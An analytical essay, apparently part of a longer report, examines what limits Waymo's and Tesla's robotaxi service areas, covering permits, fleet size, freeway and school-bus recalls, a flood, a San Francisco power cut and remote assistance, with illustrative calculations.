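California is the best test of whether permits set the boundaries of Waymo's service. In August, the state approved wider service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and new service in San Diego and Sacramento (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A company that wants to change its driverless passenger service in a way that affects its passenger safety plan must submit a new plan to the California Public Utilities Commission, as Waymo did for its proposed expansion.

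San Diego came close to being a city where Waymo was technically ready to launch but lacked permission. Waymo was preparing driverless rides for employees there in July. In August it received what *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) calls the final approval, and public rides began on September 1. Denver and Tampa, which did not need California's permission, started the driverless stage at about the same time and opened on the same day. The permit was necessary, but it probably delayed San Diego's last stage by a few weeks at most. It may have had a larger effect earlier, when Waymo was deciding which cities to prepare.

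Sacramento, by contrast, received approval together with San Diego but was not among the 15 cities with public service in November, so permission was not enough there. Waymo may not have finished preparing the software, or it may have lacked cars or a depot.

Fleet size explains some of the boundaries inside a city. Haberler's *Waymo, Las Vegas'ta halka açık robotaksi hizmetini başlatıyor* (2026) reported that the Las Vegas service would start with a few dozen cars, and in October it covered 24 square miles. If n free cars are at random points in an area of A square miles, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is about ½√(A/n). With 12 free cars, that distance is 0.7 miles in an area of 24 square miles and 2.2 miles in one of 240. A company with few cars therefore has good reason to keep the area small, even if its software could handle a larger one.

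Waymo began carrying invited riders from the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, but it opened to everyone in Orlando after 50 days, in Dallas after 161, in Houston after 177 and in San Antonio after 232. State law cannot explain the differences among the three Texas cities. The cars were already driving without anyone at the wheel, and the invitations restricted who could ride rather than where. A gradual increase in cars and support staff is a more likely reason for the waits than unfamiliar streets, though Waymo may also have wanted more local experience before it took on more trips.

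Service areas are small even where demand is strong. Tens of thousands of people signed up in each of Denver, San Diego and Tampa before service launched. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its interest list before it opened the service to everyone. Demand better explains where service starts, since airports, stadiums and city centres produce many trips. It may also explain why no company has hurried to serve small towns, where cars would spend more time empty.

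Suburbs far from a depot are more expensive to serve because Waymo's electric cars must return to charge, and each empty trip takes a car out of service. In London, the company was setting up several service centres before it had permission to carry passengers without a driver. The costs of depots and charging favour expanding outward from existing depots, which fits the October additions around Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area. Waymo might also expand this way if it were moving cautiously into streets similar to those it already knew, so the shape of the boundary alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

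Mapping costs money too, but it does not seem to take long. In London, Waymo went from manual driving to supervised self-driving in about four months, and mapping was only part of the manual work. Keeping the maps current may be harder, because a map becomes less useful whenever a city moves a lane or a signal. Waymo says its AI-based mapping system updates the maps continuously. If ordinary trips supply much of the data, upkeep should be cheap on busy streets and more expensive on roads with few passengers.

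Liability is a weaker explanation for exactly where the boundary lies. Waymo extended its Los Angeles service to Torrance in October, but California's liability law was the same on both sides of the old boundary. Liability matters more when the risk is uncertain, because a company that must pay for crashes has a strong reason to avoid streets where it cannot estimate how often crashes will occur. In that case, better evidence about the software would also remove much of the liability problem.

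### Whether new cities are the main difficulty

In 2026, Waymo added ten US cities in nine months, across several states. It could not have opened so many so quickly if each had required years of technical work, even by preparing them in parallel. This weakens the claim that an unfamiliar US city is a major barrier in itself. Waymo's crash record in Austin and Atlanta also gives some reason to think that its software transfers well after preparation.

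But the comparison includes only cities that Waymo chose. Most have mild winters and wide roads, and in all of them traffic drives on the right. When Waymo had public driverless service in 15 US cities, it had not yet launched it in Detroit, London, Tokyo or New York. Most of these places have both legal obstacles and unfamiliar conditions, so their slower progress is consistent with distribution shift, but we can't tell from it how much distribution shift contributes.

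Stronger evidence comes from changes that don't involve a new city. In Dallas, Waymo already had a depot, staff, passengers and permission to operate, yet it still planned separate driverless tests before taking passengers on freeways. When it introduced the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put specialists back behind the wheel, although the same generation of software was already driving another model without them. Demand or a shortage of depots doesn't easily explain either precaution. Both suggest that Waymo expects evidence from one road type or vehicle to apply only partly to another, even in a city it knows.

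The year of preparation is harder to interpret. Waymo spends it learning local streets, but also hiring staff, building depots and obtaining approval, and these tasks can proceed together. A useful test would compare how the current software drives when it first arrives in a city, before engineers refine it, with how it drives in Phoenix or San Francisco. Waymo's launch announcements do not include such a comparison. For ordinary US cities, the short final stage and the staggered invitations suggest that the number of cars and the capacity to support them now limit the service at least as much as the software does.

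## Closed freeway lanes and school buses: faults that recurred after software fixes

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses. Both faults appeared in areas where the company already carried passengers, and both recurred after it changed the software to correct them. Distribution shift might explain the faults if the scenes differed from those in the training data, but a move to a new city cannot.

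Whether a software fix prevents a fault from recurring depends on what went wrong in the software. Suppose a car approaches a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. In a recognition failure, the software does not identify the closure. In a priority failure, it identifies the closure but gives more weight to something else, such as a truck drifting towards the car. In a rule failure, it identifies the closure but applies the wrong rule, such as treating a gap between two cones as an entrance.

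A recognition failure is distribution shift in the narrow sense only if the training data contained too few scenes of that kind, in which case more examples should help. A priority failure is not distribution shift in this sense, since it can happen in a familiar scene, and fixing it means changing how the software weighs one risk against another. The distinction is less clear in a learned planner, which also gets its priorities from examples.

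### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April to July 2026

In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to some public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone on April 11, 2026, and that five more did so on April 19. It restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Road crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before its cars arrived.

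On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). In a post quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), he said the car drove through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo again restricted freeway driving.

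Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It wrote that the cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs, so those entries were recognition failures. The Bay Area entries are harder to classify. Slade's account fits a priority failure, because a planner avoiding merging trucks might choose a gap in the cones as the safer path. But a passenger cannot see how the software ranked the hazards, and a car that had missed the closure might have swerved the same way.

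On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all of the vehicles and updates their software itself, so none had to go back to a dealer.

The remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one, and responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

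Keeping cars away from planned closures works like a temporary geofence and means the cars do not have to interpret the cones there. This method depends on accurate information from whoever closes the road, so it offers little protection when a crew starts early, closes a different lane or responds to an accident.

Waymo began the update on June 16 and finished it on June 29. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25, but Barmann reported that the public service resumed only at the end of July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo presumably used the weeks in between to test the new software without public passengers.

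### The autumn entries and California's order

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, citing recall report 26E-086). These entries happened on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

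Press accounts differ on when the Burlingame entries happened and how many vehicles the November recalls covered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* described the entries as happening "on separate occasions" and cited a report that the recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, used the recall documents to date all three entries to November 9 and gave the number of vehicles as 4,488. The 3,871 figure is the total from the June recall. Both accounts of the timing may be correct, since the three cars could have entered the closure at different times that day.

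The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the November one also covers the sixth generation, which uses a different set of sensors, so Waymo does not seem to think the older hardware is the cause.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

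Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country on November 18 and filed two recalls the next day, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, and Rivers reported that the company was staying off freeways as an interim measure.

Permits alone cannot account for Waymo's withdrawals from freeways, which helps to separate legal explanations of the operating boundary from technical ones. In April and May, Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving. In November, California acted first, but Waymo then also left freeways in states that had not ordered it to. Fear of lawsuits or further bans may have contributed to these decisions.

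### Police officers and traffic breaks

California's order also cited an incident from the day after the Burlingame entries, when a Waymo car tried to pass on the shoulder during a highway patrol traffic break and the police blocked it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* describes a traffic break as a moving roadblock. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew removes debris or deals with an accident ahead.

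A traffic break has no cones or signs, and a single image of it may look like a patrol car changing lanes. Only the car's movement over several seconds shows that nobody should pass. The software probably detected the patrol car but not the purpose of the manoeuvre, which would make this a recognition failure. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the police car was swerving with its lights on. This supports Marcus's view that people can rely on general knowledge in unfamiliar scenes.

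The recall for manually directed intersections followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the car stopped as directed, then moved off when it could no longer see the officer.

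If so, the car recognized the officer and the signal, and the failure was in its rules. An instruction to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, whether or not the driver can still see the officer. To correct this, the software has to store the instruction and keep acting on it; training it on more pictures of officers would not help. Uber's car in Tempe similarly lost earlier evidence.

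Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus while children were getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

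Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. These are useful when a bus is trying to pull out. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

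The cars had stopped or begun to stop, so the software had detected the bus, but it wrongly prioritized clearing the way over staying still. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus before the stop arm had folded back. The May 2026 flood recall concerned a similar gap between detection and action, since a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

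When the school-bus fault appeared, the output of the prediction software had changed, but the streets and buses had not. The part of the system that decided when to move therefore received different inputs from the same scenes. This resembles distribution shift, but the change arose inside the system. A geofence cannot prevent it, and testing the new prediction method on its own might not reveal it, because the method could be more accurate on average and still make the car misjudge its position in front of a school bus.

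Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. On December 10, after the update was complete, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between September 25 and November 14, and knew of no collisions.

Violations continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate, could lead to a new or wider recall. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB is also investigating the bus incidents.

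The fix may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the cars passed 10 buses illegally in the two months before the update was complete and 12 in the next eight months of school. Most violations would then have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. Waymo's fleet also grew, which would have led to more encounters with buses. NHTSA's statement covers all the incidents it identified, so we cannot tell from it how many of Austin's 19 violations came after the fix.

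Waymo told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. Citations can also be far fewer than violations. NHTSA's table lists eight citations from the Austin district, which documented 19 violations, although the two counts may cover different periods.

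### New variants or an incomplete repair

In November, as in May, cars drove past cones into freeway lanes under construction. The June remedy was meant to prevent this, so it was incomplete at best, and the November 6 update did not stop the entries either. The earlier measures in Phoenix had also failed to prevent the Bay Area entries, although those measures may have dealt mainly with planned ramp closures.

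The same outcome can have different causes, however. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to the California DMV, but his link leads to the federal recall report. If the words are Waymo's, they suggest that the main problem in the autumn was recognition. The June update might then have corrected the cars' priorities, while the cars still failed to recognize some closures.

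Waymo could test this by replaying recordings from May 18 in simulation with the software its cars were using in October. If the simulated cars still entered the closed lanes, the original fault would remain. If they stayed out in the May scenes but entered in the Burlingame ones, some difference in the later closures must have changed how the software responded. Those closures would then technically be new variants, even if a human driver would hardly notice the difference, such as wider gaps between the cones.

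The number of entries into closed lanes does not show whether the June update helped. The June report describes 13 entries on three days in April and May, and the November report lists 11 between October 1 and November 9. To compare the two periods, we would need to know how many closed lanes the cars approached in each. Entries also cluster, because every car runs similar software and each car that reaches a confusing closure may make the same mistake.

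Waymo's account of the school-bus fault suggests more than one cause. Its engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing extended stop arms, so some cars must have been passing them before the increase. The November 2025 update also changed other aspects of how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo may therefore have removed the cause that appeared in August and left older ones in place. That would fit Koopman's warning that fixing failures one at a time may remove only a small part of the risk. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

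### Waymo's reply about safety

Waymo says it knows of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. It describes the recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology and says its cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. It added that cars with the school-bus fault could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives no figures.

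The absence of injuries is weak evidence that driving through closed lanes is safe. The two freeway recalls cover 24 entries, and Barmann reported in July that the earlier incidents had caused no deaths or injuries. By the rule of three, 24 entries without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as 3/24, or one in eight. The true uncertainty is larger because seven cars entered on the same day, so the entries were not all independent.

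Waymo's general crash record also can't show whether its cars make these mistakes more often than human drivers, because it leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. It doesn't include a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so a fleet can have a low crash rate and still break a particular rule too often. A fair comparison would measure how often Waymo's cars and human drivers make each mistake per lane closure or stopped bus.

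Good sensors only partly replace the school-bus rule. Drivers have to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a person nor a lidar can see. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect, so it would hit a child who stepped out 3 metres ahead. At 5 miles per hour, the braking distance is less than half a metre. The danger therefore depends heavily on how fast the cars passed the bus.

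Children near schools do step into the road unexpectedly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)). NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating that collision separately from the school-bus violations.

On freeways, the people most at risk are workers, who may stand in a closed lane or turn their backs to traffic because they expect no cars to come through. Hogan thinks that Waymo's cars avoid obstacles well enough that a collision would be unlikely, but that regulators cannot accept even a small chance of a car driving along a road that workers believe is closed.

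### Why common situations are hard to cover

A large fleet passes lane closures and school buses every day, but both are difficult because they come in many forms. A crew may close a lane with cones, barrels, barriers, signs or a truck carrying a lighted arrow. The closure may be on the left, on the right, in the middle or on a ramp, and the car may reach it at night, in rain or in dense traffic.

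Suppose there are 5 ways to mark a closure, 4 positions, 3 kinds of lighting, 3 kinds of weather and 4 patterns of traffic, which gives 720 combinations. Suppose also that the rarer half of these account for 1 per cent of closures. A collection of 10,000 closures would then contain only about 100 examples of the 360 rare combinations. If those examples were distributed among them at random, about three quarters of the rare combinations would have no example.

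A fleet that passed 1,000 closures a day would meet 10 of the rare kinds daily. Even if its software handled 98 per cent of those correctly, a car would enter a closed lane about once every five days. These figures are invented, but they show how a fleet can have thousands of examples of closures and still make regular mistakes. The Good-Turing estimate can be used to measure the same problem from a log of real events.

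The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because software does not need an example of every combination. A network that has learned to recognize cones on dry nights and rainy days will often recognize them on rainy nights too. Generalizing is harder when a small difference changes what the car should do. Two rows of cones can mark a closed lane or guide traffic through an open one, and the software has to distinguish the two by how the rows begin and where other vehicles are going.

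School buses raise similar problems. A car may have to stop for a bus on an undivided road but not when a median separates them, and the exact rule varies between states. Software trained in one state can therefore face concept shift in another. A parked truck may also hide the bus's stop arm, or the arm may fold back just as a late child runs across the road.

As with Uber's braking delay, correcting one mistake can make another more likely. A car that is less likely to move out of the way will wait properly for a school bus but may block an ambulance. Developers therefore have to test each fix both where the old behaviour failed and where it was right.

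Waymo can avoid closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways, though trips then take longer. A geofence can't exclude school buses in the same way, because they use ordinary streets throughout the cities Waymo serves. Waymo could suspend rides near schools when buses are running, but that would take its cars off the road at some of the busiest times of day.

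## Flooded roads and a power cut: conditions that affect many cars at once

A storm or a power cut can put every car in a city into unfamiliar conditions within the same hour, whereas lane closures and school buses usually affect one car at a time, or a few on the same route. Waymo faced a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and a flood in San Antonio in April 2026.

### The flood in San Antonio

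On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo said that its cars might slow but not stop for floodwater on faster roads. The company did not give a cause. The software may have treated the water like other uncertain obstacles, for which slowing down is often enough, or it may have avoided stopping because the lane was fast. But slowing down does not help in deep water, because a car floats once it displaces its own weight of water. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and measures 4.7 by 1.9 metres would float when the water rises roughly 2.2/(4.7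 × 1.9), or 0.25 metres, above its underside. A current can push it off the road in shallower water, because the tyres lose grip as the water supports more of the car's weight.

As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain on the day of the flood, without changing how they drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. All 3,791 recalled vehicles received the new limits that day. As of NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated May 11, the final remedy was still under development, and the regulator required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Traffic Technology Today reported a series of flood incidents in Texas, but Waymo's recall report describes only one.

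Narrowing the domain is quick because it needs no new training data, but it reduces service. Suppose a road floods on 2 days a year and Waymo keeps its cars off it on 20 days to be safe. Passengers lose the route on 18 days when the cars could have used it. The restriction also fails if a creek rises before the forecast changes, and the car then has to recognize the danger and stop.

The flood restriction is unusually clear evidence of why a boundary exists. Permits, depots and demand did not change on April 20. Waymo withdrew from some roads in some weather because its software could not handle them reliably. It is less certain that distribution shift caused the fault, because the car detected the water and the software may then have chosen the wrong response, as it did with the school buses.

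### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure probably counts crossings rather than signals, since many cars would have passed through the same junctions.

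A car could also send remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited for the answer. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. From about 3 p.m., Waymo called some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or return them to depots.

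Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met California's definition of needing outside help. Waymo pointed out that the total included stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion caused by the power cut. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

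San Francisco's agencies recorded problems with Waymo cars earlier than Waymo's timeline suggests. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Another stopped car later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. In seven of the recorded incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles.

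The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most of its staff were too busy to record such problems, so the true number was probably higher. The agencies acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. A city supervisor quoted in The Voice of San Francisco said California law requires an answer within 30 seconds. In an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

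### Why the requests piled up

A manageable number of requests for help can become unmanageable when many cars ask at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. If the requests are spread out evenly, 100 arrive per hour, which is less than one person's work. A company with 10 people on duty then has about twelve times the staff it needs.

Now suppose all 1,000 cars send a request within ten minutes. The same 10 people can answer 20 requests per minute, but 100 arrive each minute. After ten minutes they have answered 200, and 800 cars are still waiting. The last car in the queue waits another 40 minutes. Each car has sent only one request, so the average number of requests per car doesn't reflect the delay.

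Stopped cars can also create more requests for help by blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Waymo said its approach had worked in smaller outages, but this was weak evidence about a larger one. Waits stay short while staff can answer requests faster than they arrive, then grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. A company could go through many small outages without learning how close it was to that point.

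Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports him, since the cars could usually cross dark junctions. But Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation, so the software contributed to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gave a partly different explanation, which was that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. If lost connections stopped some of the cars, extra staff would not have helped them.

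The power cut was a covariate shift for the whole service. Dark signals became much more common, but the right response to them stayed the same. The driving software handled most of them, but the remote staff could not keep up with the new mix of situations.

Most safety calculations, including the rule of three, treat failures as independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day, for an average of one stuck car a day. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars will get stuck on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If instead all the cars get stuck together on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but the city has 1,000 stuck cars about every three years. A low average failure rate therefore can't rule out a day when many cars get stuck at once.

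Shared software makes many cars more likely to fail on the same day, just as it led several cars into the same closed lanes. Human drivers also enter floodwater and get confused at dark traffic lights, but they make different decisions, and some turn back. Mileage is a poor measure of evidence about storms, because 1,000 cars that drive through one storm record thousands of miles but only one storm.

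### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo added an alert that tells its staff when cars suddenly send more requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests.

The mark helps because a signal that looks dark may be lit but hard to see. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 1,000 is dark, and the cameras miss the light on 1 in 1,000 of the others. Only about half the signals that look dark are then actually dark, so it makes sense for the car to request confirmation. In a blackout where 9 signals in 10 are dark, a signal that looks dark is dark over 99.9 per cent of the time, and the car can proceed without confirmation. Waymo has to remove the mark promptly when the power returns, or the cars will too readily classify signals as dark.

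This change deals only with power cuts. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued more broadly in Insurance Journal (2025) for federal rules that require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

California's regulators have treated the problem partly as a matter of planning. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and they approved its expansion in August after it answered. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) also records a protest from San Diego's transit operator, which cited the power cut and feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolleys. Staff rejected the protest because the DMV, not the commission, judges whether the cars can operate safely. The approval therefore does not show that Waymo could handle another outage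 of the same size.

### How much help driverless cars receive

Waymo said in February, in *Advice, not control* (2026), that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. It had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant. Rivers reported that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November. If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each would have served about 64 vehicles.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026), what their remote staff do. Waymo wrote that its remote assistants' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, while a US team handles collisions and contact with the police. Specialists can also use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off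 a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo had never used it outside training when it wrote the letter.

Tesla allows more direct control, and its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, according to Tesla's letter. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does not allow remote driving. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer cars available when they have too much work. This could limit new trips in an emergency, but it would not free cars that were already stuck.

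All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that its assistants give advice and do not drive. It considers the raw number of requests misleading because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers.

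Waymo's published totals show that its assistants can't be driving the whole fleet. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 70 × 168, or 11,760, hours of work a week. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. Even if no assistant were ever idle, each car could have one person's attention for an average of only about 6 per cent of its driving time.

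But the same totals do not rule out frequent help. If each answer took 10 seconds, 70 assistants could give about 4.2 million answers a week, or roughly one per mile. The most useful figure would be how often a car can't continue until a person answers. It would leave out questions the car resolves by itself, which would meet Waymo's objection to publishing raw requests.

Waymo's cars are still driverless when they receive remote advice, but the service depends on the people who give it, as the queue in San Francisco showed. Remote advice can also affect safety. Markey's staff cite an NTSB investigation of a case where a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation.

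### Hazards inside the geofence

A geofence limits where a car drives but doesn't control the conditions there. Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022, but its experience of the streets did not prevent the backlog. The geofence may even increase this kind of risk by concentrating a fleet in an area where a failure at one substation can affect hundreds of cars.

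Limits on when and in what weather the cars drive can cover some of the hazards that a map boundary misses. They work best with advance warning, which is common before a storm. A power cut or an earthquake may come without warning, so the cars have to get out of the way after it has begun. Suspending new trips is not enough. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

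San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet and service area grow. They also want companies to test the plans with local emergency services. Larger fleets need such plans even if the software improves, because twice as many cars can send twice as many requests in the same few minutes. A company that cannot answer that many requests has a reason to limit how many cars it runs in a city, even if each car can drive well on the streets there.

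## Tesla: supervised almost everywhere, driverless in a few zones

Waymo spent about a year preparing some of its recent cities before it carried public passengers. Tesla is trying to avoid most of that work by training one system on driving from almost everywhere its cars go. If unfamiliar streets are the main reason for geofences, Tesla should need geofences less than any other company.

Tesla's customers can use Full Self-Driving (FSD) on most roads where Tesla sells it, as long as the driver supervises. By October 2025 they had driven 6 billion miles this way, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*. A year later, Tesla's driverless taxis ran only in marked zones in six metropolitan areas (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa). Customers could use supervised FSD both inside and outside those zones, so a lack of footage from outside is unlikely to explain the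 boundaries.

### Cameras and a very large fleet

Tesla's cars rely on cameras to see the road. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021 and does not install lidar. It trains its end-to-end model on short video clips from customers' cars, and the cars do not need a high-definition map like Waymo's.

Because cameras are cheap, Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect data from roads that a test fleet would never visit. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla said its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day, including miles people drive themselves. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a one-in-10-billion-mile event about every seven weeks. Tesla concluded that FSD could react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

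This is a serious answer to Koopman's point about the heavy tail, because Tesla's customers would encounter even a surprise that occurs once per 100 billion miles, like those in the earlier example, about once every 16 months. But Tesla still has to find the clip of it, work out what the car should have done, and collect enough similar clips for the network to learn from.

A larger network can learn more of these rare cases. The Chinese commentary *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026) reports that version 15 of the software has about 10 billion adjustable values, ten times as many as version 14. Tesla is developing version 15 as seven separate improvements, and had deployed about 40 per cent of the work to its robotaxi fleet by September.

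### The zones from Austin to Miami

Tesla opened its first zone in Austin in June 2025. The service had about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The table shows how the service changed afterwards; dashes mark missing figures.

| Date | Zone | Area | Cars | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin | – | About 12 | Yes |
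| April 2026 | Houston | About 25 square miles | – | – |
| June 2026 | Austin | Larger than before | Dozens | No |
| July 2026 | Miami | A small section of the city | – | No |
| October 2026 | Houston | Extended to downtown and Bellaire | 34 | No |
| November 2026 | Miami | About 59 square miles | – | No |

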